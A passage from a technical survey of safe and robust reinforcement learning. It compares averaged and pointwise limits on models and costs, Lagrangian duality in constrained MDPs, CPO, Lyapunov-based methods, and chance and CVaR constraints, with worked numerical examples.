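If a model's error is at most ε at every pair, its average error is also at most ε under any weighting distribution. With the same reference, distance and ε, the averaged set therefore contains the pointwise set:

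𝒫_pointwise ⊆ 𝒫_averaged.

A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so for every policy π,

min over 𝒫_averaged of J(π, P) ≤ min over 𝒫_pointwise of J(π, P).

Replacing the pointwise model limit with an average therefore strengthens the adversary and makes an exact solution more cautious.

Suppose one route succeeds only if a critical step succeeds, which has probability 0.9 under the reference, and the state-action pair at that step has 1% of the weight. The error is the squared total variation distance, which here equals the squared change in the step's success probability, and the limit is ε = 0.01. The pointwise limit lets the success probability fall only to 0.8, since 0.1² = 0.01. The averaged limit lets it fall to zero, since 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0081, which is below ε. If another route is known to succeed with probability 0.5, the pointwise solution takes the first route and the averaged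 solution takes the second. When the reference is correct, choosing the averaged solution lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5.

For a limit on the agent's cost, the same relaxation enlarges the set of policies instead. If c(s, a) must be at most 0.1 only on average, rather than at every pair the policy visits, a policy may incur a cost of 10 on 1% of its steps and nothing on the rest. The agent maximises reward over this larger set, so it will use the extra freedom whenever that increases its reward.

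| | Limit on the agent's cost | Limit on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging enlarges | The set of policies | The set of models |
| Guaranteed return of the exact solution | Rises or stays the same | Falls or stays the same |
| Main danger | Rare, severe costs | Reward lost to implausible models |

A guarantee on the return therefore stays valid when the model limit is relaxed, but relaxing a cost limit can remove the protection the designer wanted. The guarantee does not make the policy safe, however, because the adversary here only lowers the reward. If the policy must also keep its cost within a limit under every allowed model, a larger model set makes that limit harder to meet.

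These comparisons apply to exact solutions. WR²L and RAMBO only approximate them, so either can be less cautious than an exact solution of the pointwise problem.

### What to hold fixed in a comparison

Kumar and colleagues nevertheless describe non-rectangular sets as less conservative. They compare their set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, rather than with a pointwise limit with the same ε.

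Suppose errors b₁ and b₂ at two equally weighted pairs lower the return by b₁ + 7b₂, and the average of b₁² and b₂² can be at most 0.005. The adversary lowers the return most by putting almost all of the allowed squared error on the second pair.

| Model set | Largest allowed errors | Worst loss of return |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, same ε | 0.071 at each pair | 0.57 |
| Averaged | 0.1 at either pair, but not at both | 0.71 |
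| Smallest rectangular set around the averaged one | 0.1 at both pairs | 0.80 |

In a continuous space, an averaged constraint usually gives a single state-action pair zero weight, so a model can predict anything there without using the budget ε. The smallest rectangular set containing all the models that satisfy the averaged constraint then includes every possible model. Applying the robust Bellman equation to an averaged constraint would therefore prepare the agent for the worst possible dynamics, whatever the value of ε.

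When the limits come from data, the fairer comparison fixes the level of confidence instead of ε. Li, Kuhn and Sutter study offline learning from a single recorded run, with finitely many states and actions and the long-run average reward as the objective. In the simplest case, with no actions, their model set is

Σₛ μ̂(s) · KL( P̂(· | s), P(· | s) ) ≤ ρ,

where μ̂(s) is the fraction of time that the recorded run spent in state s and P̂ is the model estimated from that run. The probability that the worst-case estimate exceeds the true reward falls roughly like exp(−ρT) with the length T of the record. For ρ = 0.001 and T = 10,000, this is about 0.00005. Li, Kuhn and Sutter prove that, for long records, no other estimator with at least this rate of decay is less conservative.

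Separate limits must be looser to give the same assurance, because rarely visited states supply little evidence. A state with 1% of the data needs a limit of roughly 100ρ. Setting every limit this way gives the smallest rectangular set that contains the averaged set, so the rectangular set is the more cautious of the two. A joint budget can therefore be the better choice statistically, even though using the same number as a pointwise limit is less cautious.

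The joint budget requires a lot of computation. Given a routine that finds a policy's worst-case reward, the number of policy updates grows as 1/η⁴, where η is the permitted error, so halving the error takes up to 16 times as many updates. The available routine's running time also grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, although the routine worked well on the test problems.

### Results for continuous states and actions

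In a continuous state space, even a rectangular set loses much of its advantage. A program cannot update V at every state, so it fits a function with a limited number of parameters. Li, Hu and colleagues point out that fitting can destroy the contraction, because the robust Bellman operator shrinks the largest error while the fit usually minimises an average squared error.

Suppose the program fits values of the form cx to two equally weighted states, x = 1 and x = 2. If the values to be fitted rise by 1 at both states, the best c rises by 0.6 and the fitted values rise by 0.6 and 1.2, so the largest change grows from 1 to 1.2. With γ = 0.99, one Bellman update followed by one fit can then enlarge an error by a factor of 1.19, and repeating the two steps may never converge.

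Li, Hu and colleagues avoid this problem with a more structured model set. They start from K simulators and let the adversary choose, separately for each state, how to weight their predictions. In an inventory problem, for example, the simulators could represent low, normal and peak demand. The adversary chooses only K weights in each state instead of an arbitrary distribution over a continuous space. Their method replaces the usual fixed-point iteration with a gradient-based one and needs only samples from the simulators. The number of samples grows like 1/η², apart from logarithmic factors and an error that depends on how well the fitted functions can represent the values. States may be continuous, but the set of actions must be finite.

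Veeravalli and colleagues allow both to be continuous. Before each policy update, their algorithm finds model parameters that are almost the worst allowed. The convergence proof assumes *gradient dominance*, under which the distance from the best achievable objective f* is at most a constant times the squared gradient:

f(x) − f* ≤ C·‖∇f(x)‖².

Gradient dominance rules out poor solutions at which the gradient vanishes, but neural networks may not satisfy it. The proof also assumes smooth functions and transition models that converge during training. Veeravalli and colleagues note that gradient dominance may itself require a rectangular set. In their experiments, which used a standard control problem with quadratic costs and a neural network model of the dynamics, robust methods designed for discrete time steps performed poorly.

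| Work | States | Actions | Limit on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Finite | Finite | One budget for all pairs |
| Li, Kuhn and Sutter | Finite | Finite | One average over the recorded data |
| Li, Hu and colleagues | Continuous | Finite | A separate mixture of simulators in each state |
| Veeravalli and colleagues | Continuous | Continuous | One bounded parameter vector |

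None of these results gives an algorithm that provably finds the worst model under an averaged limit when both states and actions are continuous, which is the problem WR²L approximates.

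## What does a limit on average cost guarantee?

Limiting the agent's cost on average makes the problem easier, because one constraint on the total replaces a constraint at every state-action pair. The CMDP limit C(π) ≤ d works this way, and Wachi and colleagues list it among the most popular formulations of safety. Limiting the model on average, by contrast, makes the worst model hard to find.

### A single linear constraint

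If an agent follows one policy with probability q and another otherwise, its visitation distribution is the same mixture of the two policies' distributions. Its return and its cost are therefore mixtures too. In this sense both are linear in the visitation distribution ν. Kushwaha and colleagues use this to write a CMDP with finitely many states and actions as a linear programme. The unknowns are the weights ν(s, a) ≥ 0, which must satisfy

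Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ)·μ₀(s) + γ·Σ P(s | s′, a′)·ν(s′, a′) for every state s,

where μ₀ is the distribution of starting states and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The condition makes the weight of each state equal to what flows into it from the start and from other states.

In a continuous space this programme has infinitely many unknowns, so algorithms adjust the parameters θ of a policy network instead. Linearity is then lost. If a crash takes two wrong actions in a row, each with probability q, its probability is q². But the gradient of the cost has the same form as the gradient of the return:

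∇C(π_θ) = E[ Q_C(s, a)·∇log π_θ(a | s) ] / (1 − γ), with (s, a) drawn from ν.

Q_C(s, a) is the expected discounted cost from the state-action pair (s, a) onwards. A program can estimate it from runs of the policy, without derivatives of the transition model. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier λ, the program can also combine reward and cost into a single reward r − λc and use any standard learning algorithm.

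The number of runs needed to estimate C(π) does not depend on the dimension of the space. The car's discounted crash cost lies between 0 and 1, so the average over 1,000 runs has a standard error of at most 0.016. The same bound would hold for a robot with 100 state variables.

### When the right multiplier gives the exact answer

Let J* be the highest return that the limit allows, and define the *dual function*

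D(λ) = max over π of { J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d) }.

The penalty does not lower the objective for a policy that respects the limit, so D(λ) ≥ J* for every λ ≥ 0. The *duality gap* is the difference between the smallest D(λ) and J*. If this gap is zero, some multiplier λ gives D(λ) = J*, the value of the constrained problem.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare, C(π) < d, which is known as *Slater's condition*. In the proof, mixing the best policies for two limits gives a policy that meets a weighted average of the limits and earns the same weighted average of the returns. J* is therefore a concave function of d, and the slope of its tangent at the chosen limit is the multiplier. The result covers continuous states and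 actions, provided the agent can choose among all randomized policies.

The car example shows why random policies matter. With d = 0.1, the best mixture of never braking (return 27.99, cost 0.87) and braking after 0.2 seconds (return 26.67, no cost) hits the wall in 11.5% of runs and has an average return of 26.82. A single policy can achieve this by choosing randomly between the two when the car is 26 metres from the wall. The smallest D(λ) for these policies is also 26.82, at λ = 1.52, where both score equally well. If the car could not randomise, the best return within the limit would be 26.67, which is 0.15 below the smallest D(λ).

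The mixture also shows that a limit on average cost can permit deliberate crashes. The agent drives into the wall in more than a tenth of its runs because doing so earns the most reward the limit allows.

### What a limited policy class changes

A network with finitely many parameters cannot represent every random policy. Paternain and colleagues therefore consider networks that can match any policy to within ε at every state, measured by the integral of |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| over the actions. With one constraint, the smallest value of the network's dual function falls short of J* by at most

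(B_r + λ_ε·B_c)·ε / (1 − γ),

where B_r and B_c bound the reward and cost of one step, and λ_ε is the best multiplier after tightening the limit by B_c·ε/(1 − γ).

For the car, B_r = 2, B_c = 1 and γ = 0.99. If ε is above 0.001, the tightened limit is negative, so no policy meets it and the bound is infinite. With ε = 0.0005 and a multiplier of 1.5, the shortfall is at most 0.18. Common networks do not guarantee any such ε. Paternain and colleagues point out that most return only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every distribution over actions.

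Their theorem also leaves open how to find the best policy for a given λ. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the search for the multipliers relatively simple, but computing each value of D(λ) requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Paternain and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ, the gap nearly vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when they replaced the exact solution with a single gradient step. Coarser policies, which had to treat neighbouring cells alike, left larger gaps, and the coarsest never learned a successful route.

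A zero duality gap also requires fixed dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap becomes positive once a transition probability is uncertain.

### Policies that swing around the limit

Even with a zero duality gap, training may not settle on a policy that meets the limit. When λ is below 1.52, the car's best response is never to brake. The cost is then 0.87, which exceeds the limit of 0.1 by 0.77, and the algorithm raises λ in proportion to this excess. Once λ passes 1.52, the best response is to brake in time. The cost is then zero, and λ falls in proportion to the unused 0.1. Training therefore alternates between the two policies, and about 11.5% of the updates produce the one that always crashes. The average cost over all updates is 0.1, as required, but the last policy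 either always crashes or uses none of the permitted cost.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, observed this oscillation in a problem with just two actions. Most guarantees for such methods apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, so a user would have to store them all and pick one at random. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, note that guarantees on the average allow slack at some updates to offset violations at others, and that averaging the parameters of neural networks is generally not meaningful.

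Lu and colleagues add a reward for randomness, so the best policy for each λ is unique and changes smoothly with λ. For the car, the probability of releasing the pedal at 26 metres then rises gradually as λ falls, so some λ gives the required 11.5%. They prove that the final policy comes within η of the best return and of the limits after a number of policy gradient evaluations that grows like 1/η^3.5, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving η takes about 11 times as many evaluations. In an earlier result for several constraints, which applied only to runs of fixed length, the number grew like 1/η^10, so halving η took about 1,000 times as many. The new rate holds for finite state and action spaces and, with sufficiently expressive features, for policies whose action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of those features. It does not cover neural networks.

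Wolf and colleagues drop the multiplier and subtract a fixed weight β times the squared excess over the limit from the objective. They developed the method for agents that explore as widely as possible under constraints, including limits on cumulative cost. They prove that the final policy is near-optimal, with a violation of at most η. Such penalties typically leave a small violation. For the car, each unit of extra cost raises the return by 1.52, so the best excess is 1.52/(2β), or 0.0076 for β = 100. The proof again assumes finitely many states and actions, although they also tested the method on two continuous control tasks.

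### Limiting the change in the policy

An algorithm that has to respect the limit during training needs to predict the cost of a new policy before running it. Let V_C(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s under the current policy π. The *cost advantage* A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s) measures how much extra cost an action brings if the agent takes it once and then returns to π. For any new policy π′,

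C(π′) = C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

with states from the visits of π′ and actions from π′. The program has no such states yet, so it uses states that π visited.

This substitution can be badly wrong. For example, a car that starts 30 metres from the wall and always brakes fully stops with 5 metres to spare. At any state on its path, it could release the brake for a tenth of a second and then brake again without harm, so the predicted cost of never braking is zero, while the true cost is 0.87. The prediction is accurate only for small changes in the policy, so algorithms confine each update to a *trust region* around the current policy.

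Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived an update that limits the largest KL divergence between the old and new action distributions over all states. They called it impractical because of the large number of constraints and limited the average over visited states instead:

E[ KL( π(· | s), π′(· | s) ) ] ≤ δ.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" introduced a limit δ on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, taken over visited states, as a heuristic replacement for a limit on the maximum. In the paper's experiments, the average performed about as well as the maximum. However, in a state that accounts for 1% of visits, the policy can still change by a KL divergence of up to 100δ.

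### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced for keeping each policy close to the limit, combines the predicted cost with this trust region. Each update solves

maximise E[ A(s, a) ] subject to C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL ≤ δ,

where A is the corresponding advantage in reward, states come from runs of π, and actions come from the new policy. For a neural network, the program approximates the reward and cost by straight lines and the KL divergence by a quadratic. With Δ for the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

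maximise gᵀΔ subject to C(π) − d + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ,

where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost and H is the Hessian of the average KL divergence. The trust region is an ellipsoid, as in WR²L, but in the space of policy parameters.

Suppose there are two parameters, with H the identity matrix, g = (1, 1), b = (0, 1) and δ = 0.02, and the current cost is 0.05 below the limit. Without the cost constraint, the best step is (0.141, 0.141), which would raise the cost by 0.141. With the constraint, the best step is (0.194, 0.05), which uses the remaining 0.05 and has a predicted gain in reward about 14% smaller.

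Achiam and colleagues also gave the average KL limit a theoretical basis. If ε_C is the largest absolute value over all states of the new policy's expected cost advantage, an exact solution of the update satisfies

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)².

The bound uses the average KL divergence over states, but ε_C is still a worst case over states. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 1, the permitted excess is 1,400, while the car's crash cost cannot exceed 1. Lowering the excess to 0.1 would require δ to be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is far too small for useful learning. The bound explains why small updates help, but it does not certify a policy at practical step sizes.

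Estimation errors can still push a policy over the limit. If no step within the trust region can bring it back under the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost most. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that this recovery is often difficult and may fail in practice. To create a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state.

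The CPO experiments trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, and to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The largest robot, a humanoid, had 102 state variables, compared with at most eight for the neural controllers with pointwise certificates. CPO kept the cost, including the added margin, close to the limit throughout training. A method that gradually updated the multiplier λ usually ended within the limit, but its cost rose sharply when the four-legged robot learned to run, because λ could not rise fast enough. Fixed penalties were very sensitive to their weight. For the same robot, a weight of 1 led to very large costs, while 5 stopped it from learning to earn any reward. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes CPO with the same average KL limit.

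### A cost budget at every state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, start from a condition at every state and arrive at the same constraint as CPO. Their Lyapunov function L(s) ≥ 0 works as a budget for the cost still to come, and must satisfy

c(s) + γ·E[ L(s′) ] ≤ L(s) for all s, and L(s₀) ≤ d,

where s₀ is the starting state. The budget at each state has to pay for the current cost and the discounted budget at the next state. Applying the inequality repeatedly along a run gives C(π) ≤ L(s₀) ≤ d.

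To construct L, one takes a policy π_B that already meets the limit and spreads its unused cost evenly over time. This gives L(s) = V_C(s) + d − C(π_B). Substituting it into the condition shows that a new policy π must satisfy

E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ ω for all s, with ω = (1 − γ)·(d − C(π_B)) and actions from π.

The condition replaces one limit on whole runs with a limit at each state. For a network with parameters θ, a linear approximation around the current parameters θ_B turns it into

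(θ − θ_B)ᵀk(s) ≤ ω for all s,

where k(s) is the gradient of the expected cost advantage at state s. Each constraint is simple, but a continuous space has infinitely many of them, and Chow and colleagues call the problem numerically intractable. They could replace them with the maximum over s, but its kinks may make gradient methods unstable. They therefore follow the example of Schulman and colleagues and average over M sampled states:

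(θ − θ_B)ᵀ·(1/M)·Σᵢ k(sᵢ) ≤ (1 − γ)·(d − C(π_B)).

Dividing by 1 − γ and moving C(π_B) to the left gives

C(π_B) + (θ − θ_B)ᵀ·(1/M)·Σᵢ k(sᵢ) / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

This is CPO's linear cost constraint, because the averaged gradient divided by 1 − γ estimates b. Averaging turns the condition at every state back into a limit on total cost.

In the car example, suppose π_B waits 0.2 seconds and then brakes, with d = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, so that ω = 0.001. If the car releases the pedal for one more step at 26 metres and then brakes, it hits the wall two seconds later at 4 metres per second. This raises the expected discounted cost at that state by 0.82. The pointwise condition allows the release with a probability of at most 0.0012. The averaged condition allows a probability of up to 0.12, because the policy can also use the allowance of all other states at this one. The pointwise condition also limits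 an expectation, so it makes the crash rarer but doesn't rule it out.

### Projecting each action

Chow and colleagues also developed a method that keeps the limit at each visited state. It extends the *safety layer*, which Dalal and colleagues introduced in 2018 for constraints on a single step. The policy network proposes an action a_θ, and the program moves it by the smallest distance that satisfies

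gᵀ(a − a_B) ≤ ω,

where a_B is the action of the safe policy and g is the gradient of Q_C with respect to the action, taken at a_B. The solution is

a = a_θ − λ(s)·g, with λ(s) = max( 0, gᵀ(a_θ − a_B) − ω ) / gᵀg.

Chow and colleagues print a plus sign before λ(s), but the constraint requires a minus. With g = (0.3, 0.4), ω = 0.1 and a proposed action that differs from a_B by (1, 0.5), the constraint's left-hand side is 0.5 and λ(s) is 1.6. The correction changes the difference to (0.52, −0.14), which makes the left-hand side exactly 0.1. The formula gives a separate multiplier for each state, so the program does not have to train another network to compute it.

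The projection depends on a learned Q_C and on a linear approximation. At 26 metres, braking slightly less than fully for one step still stops the car in time, so the true Q_C is flat around full braking and its gradient g is zero. Every action then satisfies the linear constraint, including releasing the brake, which causes a crash.

### Results on simulated and real robots

Chow and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots. The limits apply to the total cost of an episode. Where the table gives two limits, the lower is for PPO-based versions and the higher is for those based on DDPG, an algorithm that can reuse data from older policies.

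| Task | Cost | Steps per episode | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 for each step above the speed limit | 200 | 50 |
| Point mass running in a circle | 1 for each step outside the safe area | 65 | 7 |
| Point mass collecting objects | 1 for each bomb | 15 | 2 or 4 |
| Four-legged robot collecting objects | 1 for each bomb | Up to 500 | 5 or 10 |

These limits permit frequent violations; HalfCheetah, for example, may exceed its speed limit in a quarter of its steps. In experiments by Chow and colleagues, projecting actions and using an averaged constraint both quickly brought the cost below the limit, while training with a Lagrange multiplier kept it fluctuating around the limit. Projecting actions often converged faster and with fewer violations than the averaged constraint. On the circle task with DDPG, the multiplier method earned much more reward but broke the limit more often.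 Chow and colleagues tuned every method by grid search and reported its best setting. They replaced the original CPO with a PPO version that omits CPO's line search, which checks each proposed step before accepting it.

In a harder navigation task, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal beyond its view using 64 noisy distance readings, while limiting the total energy of its collisions. All methods ended above the cost threshold of 100, which Chow and colleagues attribute to approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict threshold. The Lyapunov methods still reached the goal before the collision budget ran out more often than the others did. A policy with action projection then drove a real robot for 500 metres through an office and avoided obstacles and people. The guarantee of safety at every update assumes exact calculations, a condition that the simulated navigation task did not meet.

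### Rare, severe and late costs

A policy with a cost of 1 in every episode has the same average cost as one with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and no cost in the others. Both satisfy the limit d = 1, but few designers would accept both if a cost of 1 is a scratch and a cost of 100 is a collapsed bridge.

For non-negative costs, Markov's inequality gives the only general guarantee:

Pr( total cost ≥ k ) ≤ d/k.

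If costs are nonnegative and their average is at most d = 1, Markov's inequality limits the chance of a cost of 100 or more to at most 1%. The second policy reaches that bound, so a stronger guarantee needs a limit on the tail of the cost distribution. If costs can be negative, Markov's inequality no longer applies, because negative costs in most episodes can offset a very large cost in another.

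Rare costs are also hard to estimate. A batch of 20 episodes from the second policy has an 82% chance of containing no costly episode. The estimated cost is then zero, and an algorithm with a multiplier reduces the penalty. Otherwise the estimate is at least 5, and the algorithm raises the penalty sharply. The estimates average to the correct value over many batches, but each update uses a misleading estimate.

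Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, the cost of a violation at step 500 is multiplied by 0.0066. A car that is certain to crash after 23 seconds (230 steps) has a discounted cost of 0.099, which satisfies the limit d = 0.1. The cost of a violation in the first 100 steps is multiplied by at least 0.37, so the probability of a crash in that period can be at most about 27% under the same limit.

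Designers can avoid this by adding up undiscounted cost over episodes of fixed length. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one. A limit of 0.1 on that number keeps the probability of any violation at or below 10%. For tasks that never end, *ACPO* (2023) adapts the trust region approach to the long-run average cost per step. The average weights early and late steps equally, but it suits repeated costs better than single accidents, since one crash in an endless run adds nothing to it.

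### A limit of zero

A limit on average cost gives a strict guarantee in one case, when costs are non-negative and d = 0. Every term of the expected sum must then be zero, so with probability one the agent incurs no cost at any step, even with discounting. This is the pointwise constraint for all states that the policy reaches, except on a set with probability zero.

The difficulty moves to the optimisation. No policy can have a cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the zero-gap theorem does not apply. The multiplier may also have no finite upper bound. If the gap is zero and some policy π₀ stays strictly within the limit, the best multiplier λ* satisfies

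λ* ≤ ( J* − J(π₀) ) / ( d − C(π₀) ),

because the penalised score of π₀ cannot exceed J*. As the slack in the denominator goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity. The bound of 2/φ in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), where φ is the slack of a strictly feasible policy, grows in the same way.

Only some problems require an infinite multiplier. For the crashing car, any λ above 1.52 makes braking in time better than never braking. But suppose a car gains a reward of x by exceeding the speed limit by x, at a cost of x². The penalised objective x − λx² is largest at x = 1/(2λ), which is 0.005 for λ = 100 and above zero for every finite λ, so the car still speeds.

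Training can drive the Lagrange multiplier λ up even when a moderate value would be enough. When the cost limit d is 0, the usual update adds a multiple of the measured cost to λ. That cost is never negative, so λ can rise but not fall. A policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution always has some chance of choosing an unsafe one, and each resulting violation raises λ permanently.

Wolf and colleagues require only that some policy meet the limit, even with no slack, so their theory includes d = 0. However, their guarantee allows a small expected violation η, so the policy may still have some probability of crashing. Testing can show whether that probability is acceptable, but a designer needs about 30,000 runs without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes in fewer than one run in 10,000.

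## How do constraints on the distribution of cost limit rare, severe outcomes?

*Distributional constraints* limit the probability of high costs, or a quantile or the tail of the cost, instead of its average. Let C be the total cost of one episode, and suppose that under some policy

- C = 0 with probability 0.95,
- C = 10 with probability 0.04,
- C = 100 with probability 0.01.

The mean is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4.

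Trained policies often have a similar tail of high costs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The limit was 25 per 1,000-step episode. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times that limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average across all episodes. CPO met it on one task, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

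### Chance constraints, value-at-risk and CVaR

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold:

Pr( C > d ) ≤ α.

With d = 10 and α = 0.05, the example policy passes, because only 1% of its episodes cost more than 10.

The chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on a quantile of the cost, called the *value-at-risk* (VaR). The VaR at level 1 − α is the smallest z for which Pr(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α, and the chance constraint holds exactly when this z is at most d. In the example, the 95% VaR is 0 because 95% of episodes have zero cost. It would still be 0 if the worst cost rose from 100 to a million. A limit on VaR therefore controls how often the cost exceeds d, but not by how much.

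The *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of C. For α = 0.05, the example gives (0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 100) / 0.05 = 28.

| Worst fraction α | Value-at-risk | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 14 |
| 5% | 0 | 28 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 |

Some papers, including *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026), also write CVaR as the mean of C given that C is at least the value-at-risk. This is correct for continuous distributions but fails here, because the 95% value-at-risk is 0 and every episode costs at least 0. The conditional mean therefore includes every episode and equals 1.4 instead of 28. Safety costs are often distributed this way, with many episodes costing exactly zero.

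Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the solution of a small minimisation problem:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[ max(C − ν, 0) ] / α }.

For α = 0.05, the expression in braces is 1.4/0.05 = 28 at ν = 0, 10 + 0.9/0.05 = 28 at ν = 10, and 50 + 0.5/0.05 = 60 at ν = 50. Every ν from 0 to 10 gives the minimum. CVaR is at most d if the expression is at most d for at least one ν, so a program can adjust ν as one more parameter along with the policy.

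CVaR can also serve as an objective. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy to maximise the average of its worst returns. This discourages bad outcomes but sets no limit on them.

### A violation anywhere in the episode

When safety means staying out of certain states, a designer can limit the probability of a violation at each step separately. A *joint chance constraint* instead covers the whole episode:

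Pr( sₜ is unsafe for at least one t ) ≤ δ.

By the *union bound*, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, which is the expected number of unsafe steps. If each of 100 steps is unsafe with probability 0.001, the bound is 0.1. If the steps are independent, the true probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. But if one episode in a thousand is unsafe at every step and all others are safe, the true probability is 0.001.

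Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ can therefore be too strict by a factor as large as the number of steps. Unsafe steps normally cluster in robotics, because a robot that leaves its safe area usually needs several steps to return.

Adding a state variable that records whether a violation has already occurred removes this slack, because a cost of 1 can then be assigned to only the first violation. The expected undiscounted cost of an episode then equals the probability of at least one violation, so the joint constraint can be written as a CMDP limit. It is still hard to learn from because nonzero costs are so rare.

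### Why probabilities are hard to optimise

The probability of a violation is the average of an *indicator*, which is 1 if the episode violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The indicator is constant except where it jumps between 0 and 1. If the cost limit d is 10 and a small change to the policy lowers the cost of a bad episode from 100 to 90, the indicator stays at 1. A program that differentiates the indicator through a simulator gets a slope of zero, which carries no information about the improvement.

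For a random policy, there is a way around this:

∇Pr(violation) = E[ 1(violation)·Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

This formula differentiates the probabilities of the actions, not the indicator. But every episode without a violation contributes zero, so when violations are rare, few episodes provide any information. If the probability of a violation is 0.01, even estimating that probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 episodes. The sum adds more noise because it includes every action in the episode, most of which may have had nothing to do with the violation.

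Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for a compromise between the joint constraint and the expected number of unsafe steps. They count windows of N + 1 consecutive steps. An episode with steps 0 to T contains T + 1 − N such windows, and the constraint is

E[ number of windows in which every step is safe ] ≥ T + 1 − N − δ.

The constraint limits the expected number of windows that contain a violation to at most δ. Every violation lies in some window, so the union bound over windows gives the joint constraint. With N = 0, the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps. With N = T, there is only one window, so the constraint is the joint constraint.

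The requirement does not become steadily less strict between these extremes. A single unsafe step in the middle of a long episode lies in N + 1 windows, so it counts six times when N = 5 but once when N = 0 or N = T. In practice, windows help by providing more frequent feedback than one signal per episode, because the algorithm adds a bonus λ to the reward at each step that completes a safe window. The algorithm then raises λ if the share of completely safe episodes is below 1 − δ and lowers it otherwise, so updates to this multiplier depend on the joint probability of safety for any N.

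The method applies to continuous states and actions. Chen and Paternain tested it on a simulated ball and a simulated car, with episodes of 200 steps and a target of 95% safe episodes. Each table entry gives the return, then the share of safe episodes.

| Task | Expected number of unsafe steps | Joint constraint | Windows with N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 374; 0.60 | 3; 0.61 | 380; 0.87 |
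| Ball, circle | 103; 0.63 | 18; 0.81 | 143; 0.84 |
| Ball, reach | 0.93; 0.66 | −0.66; 0.76 | 1.48; 0.80 |
| Car, run | 241; 0.56 | 71; 0.87 | 230; 0.88 |
| Car, circle | 55; 0.75 | 27; 0.96 | 64; 0.82 |
| Car, reach | 1.18; 0.89 | 0.01; 0.97 | 1.69; 0.88 |

The windows balanced return and safety better than either extreme on most tasks, but never reached the 95% target. An exact solution to any of the three problems would have reached it, so the shortfall comes from the optimisation. Only the joint constraint met the target, on two tasks, with much lower returns.

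### CVaR as a bound on a probability

CVaR offers another substitute for the indicator. For any ν below d,

1(C > d) ≤ max(C − ν, 0) / (d − ν),

because the right-hand side is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever C exceeds d. Averaging both sides gives

Pr( C > d ) ≤ E[ max(C − ν, 0) ] / (d − ν).

For any ν < d, Markov's inequality gives Pr(C > d) ≤ E[max(C − ν, 0)]/(d − ν). This bound is at most α when ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α ≤ d, which is the Rockafellar–Uryasev form of the CVaR constraint. Hence CVaR_α(C) ≤ d guarantees Pr(C > d) ≤ α.

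With ν = 0 and non-negative costs, the bound is Markov's inequality. In the example with d = 50, ν = 0 gives a bound of 2.8% and ν = 10 gives 2.25%, while the true probability is 1%. Lowering a cost from 100 to 90 reduces the bound but leaves the indicator unchanged, so only the bound reflects partial improvement.

A CVaR constraint is more conservative than a chance constraint. With d = 10 and α = 0.05, the example policy easily meets the chance constraint but has a CVaR of 28, almost three times the limit. The stricter constraint is useful if a cost of 100 is much worse than a cost of 11. If all costs above 10 are equally bad, for example because any of them means losing the robot, the CVaR constraint rules out acceptable policies.

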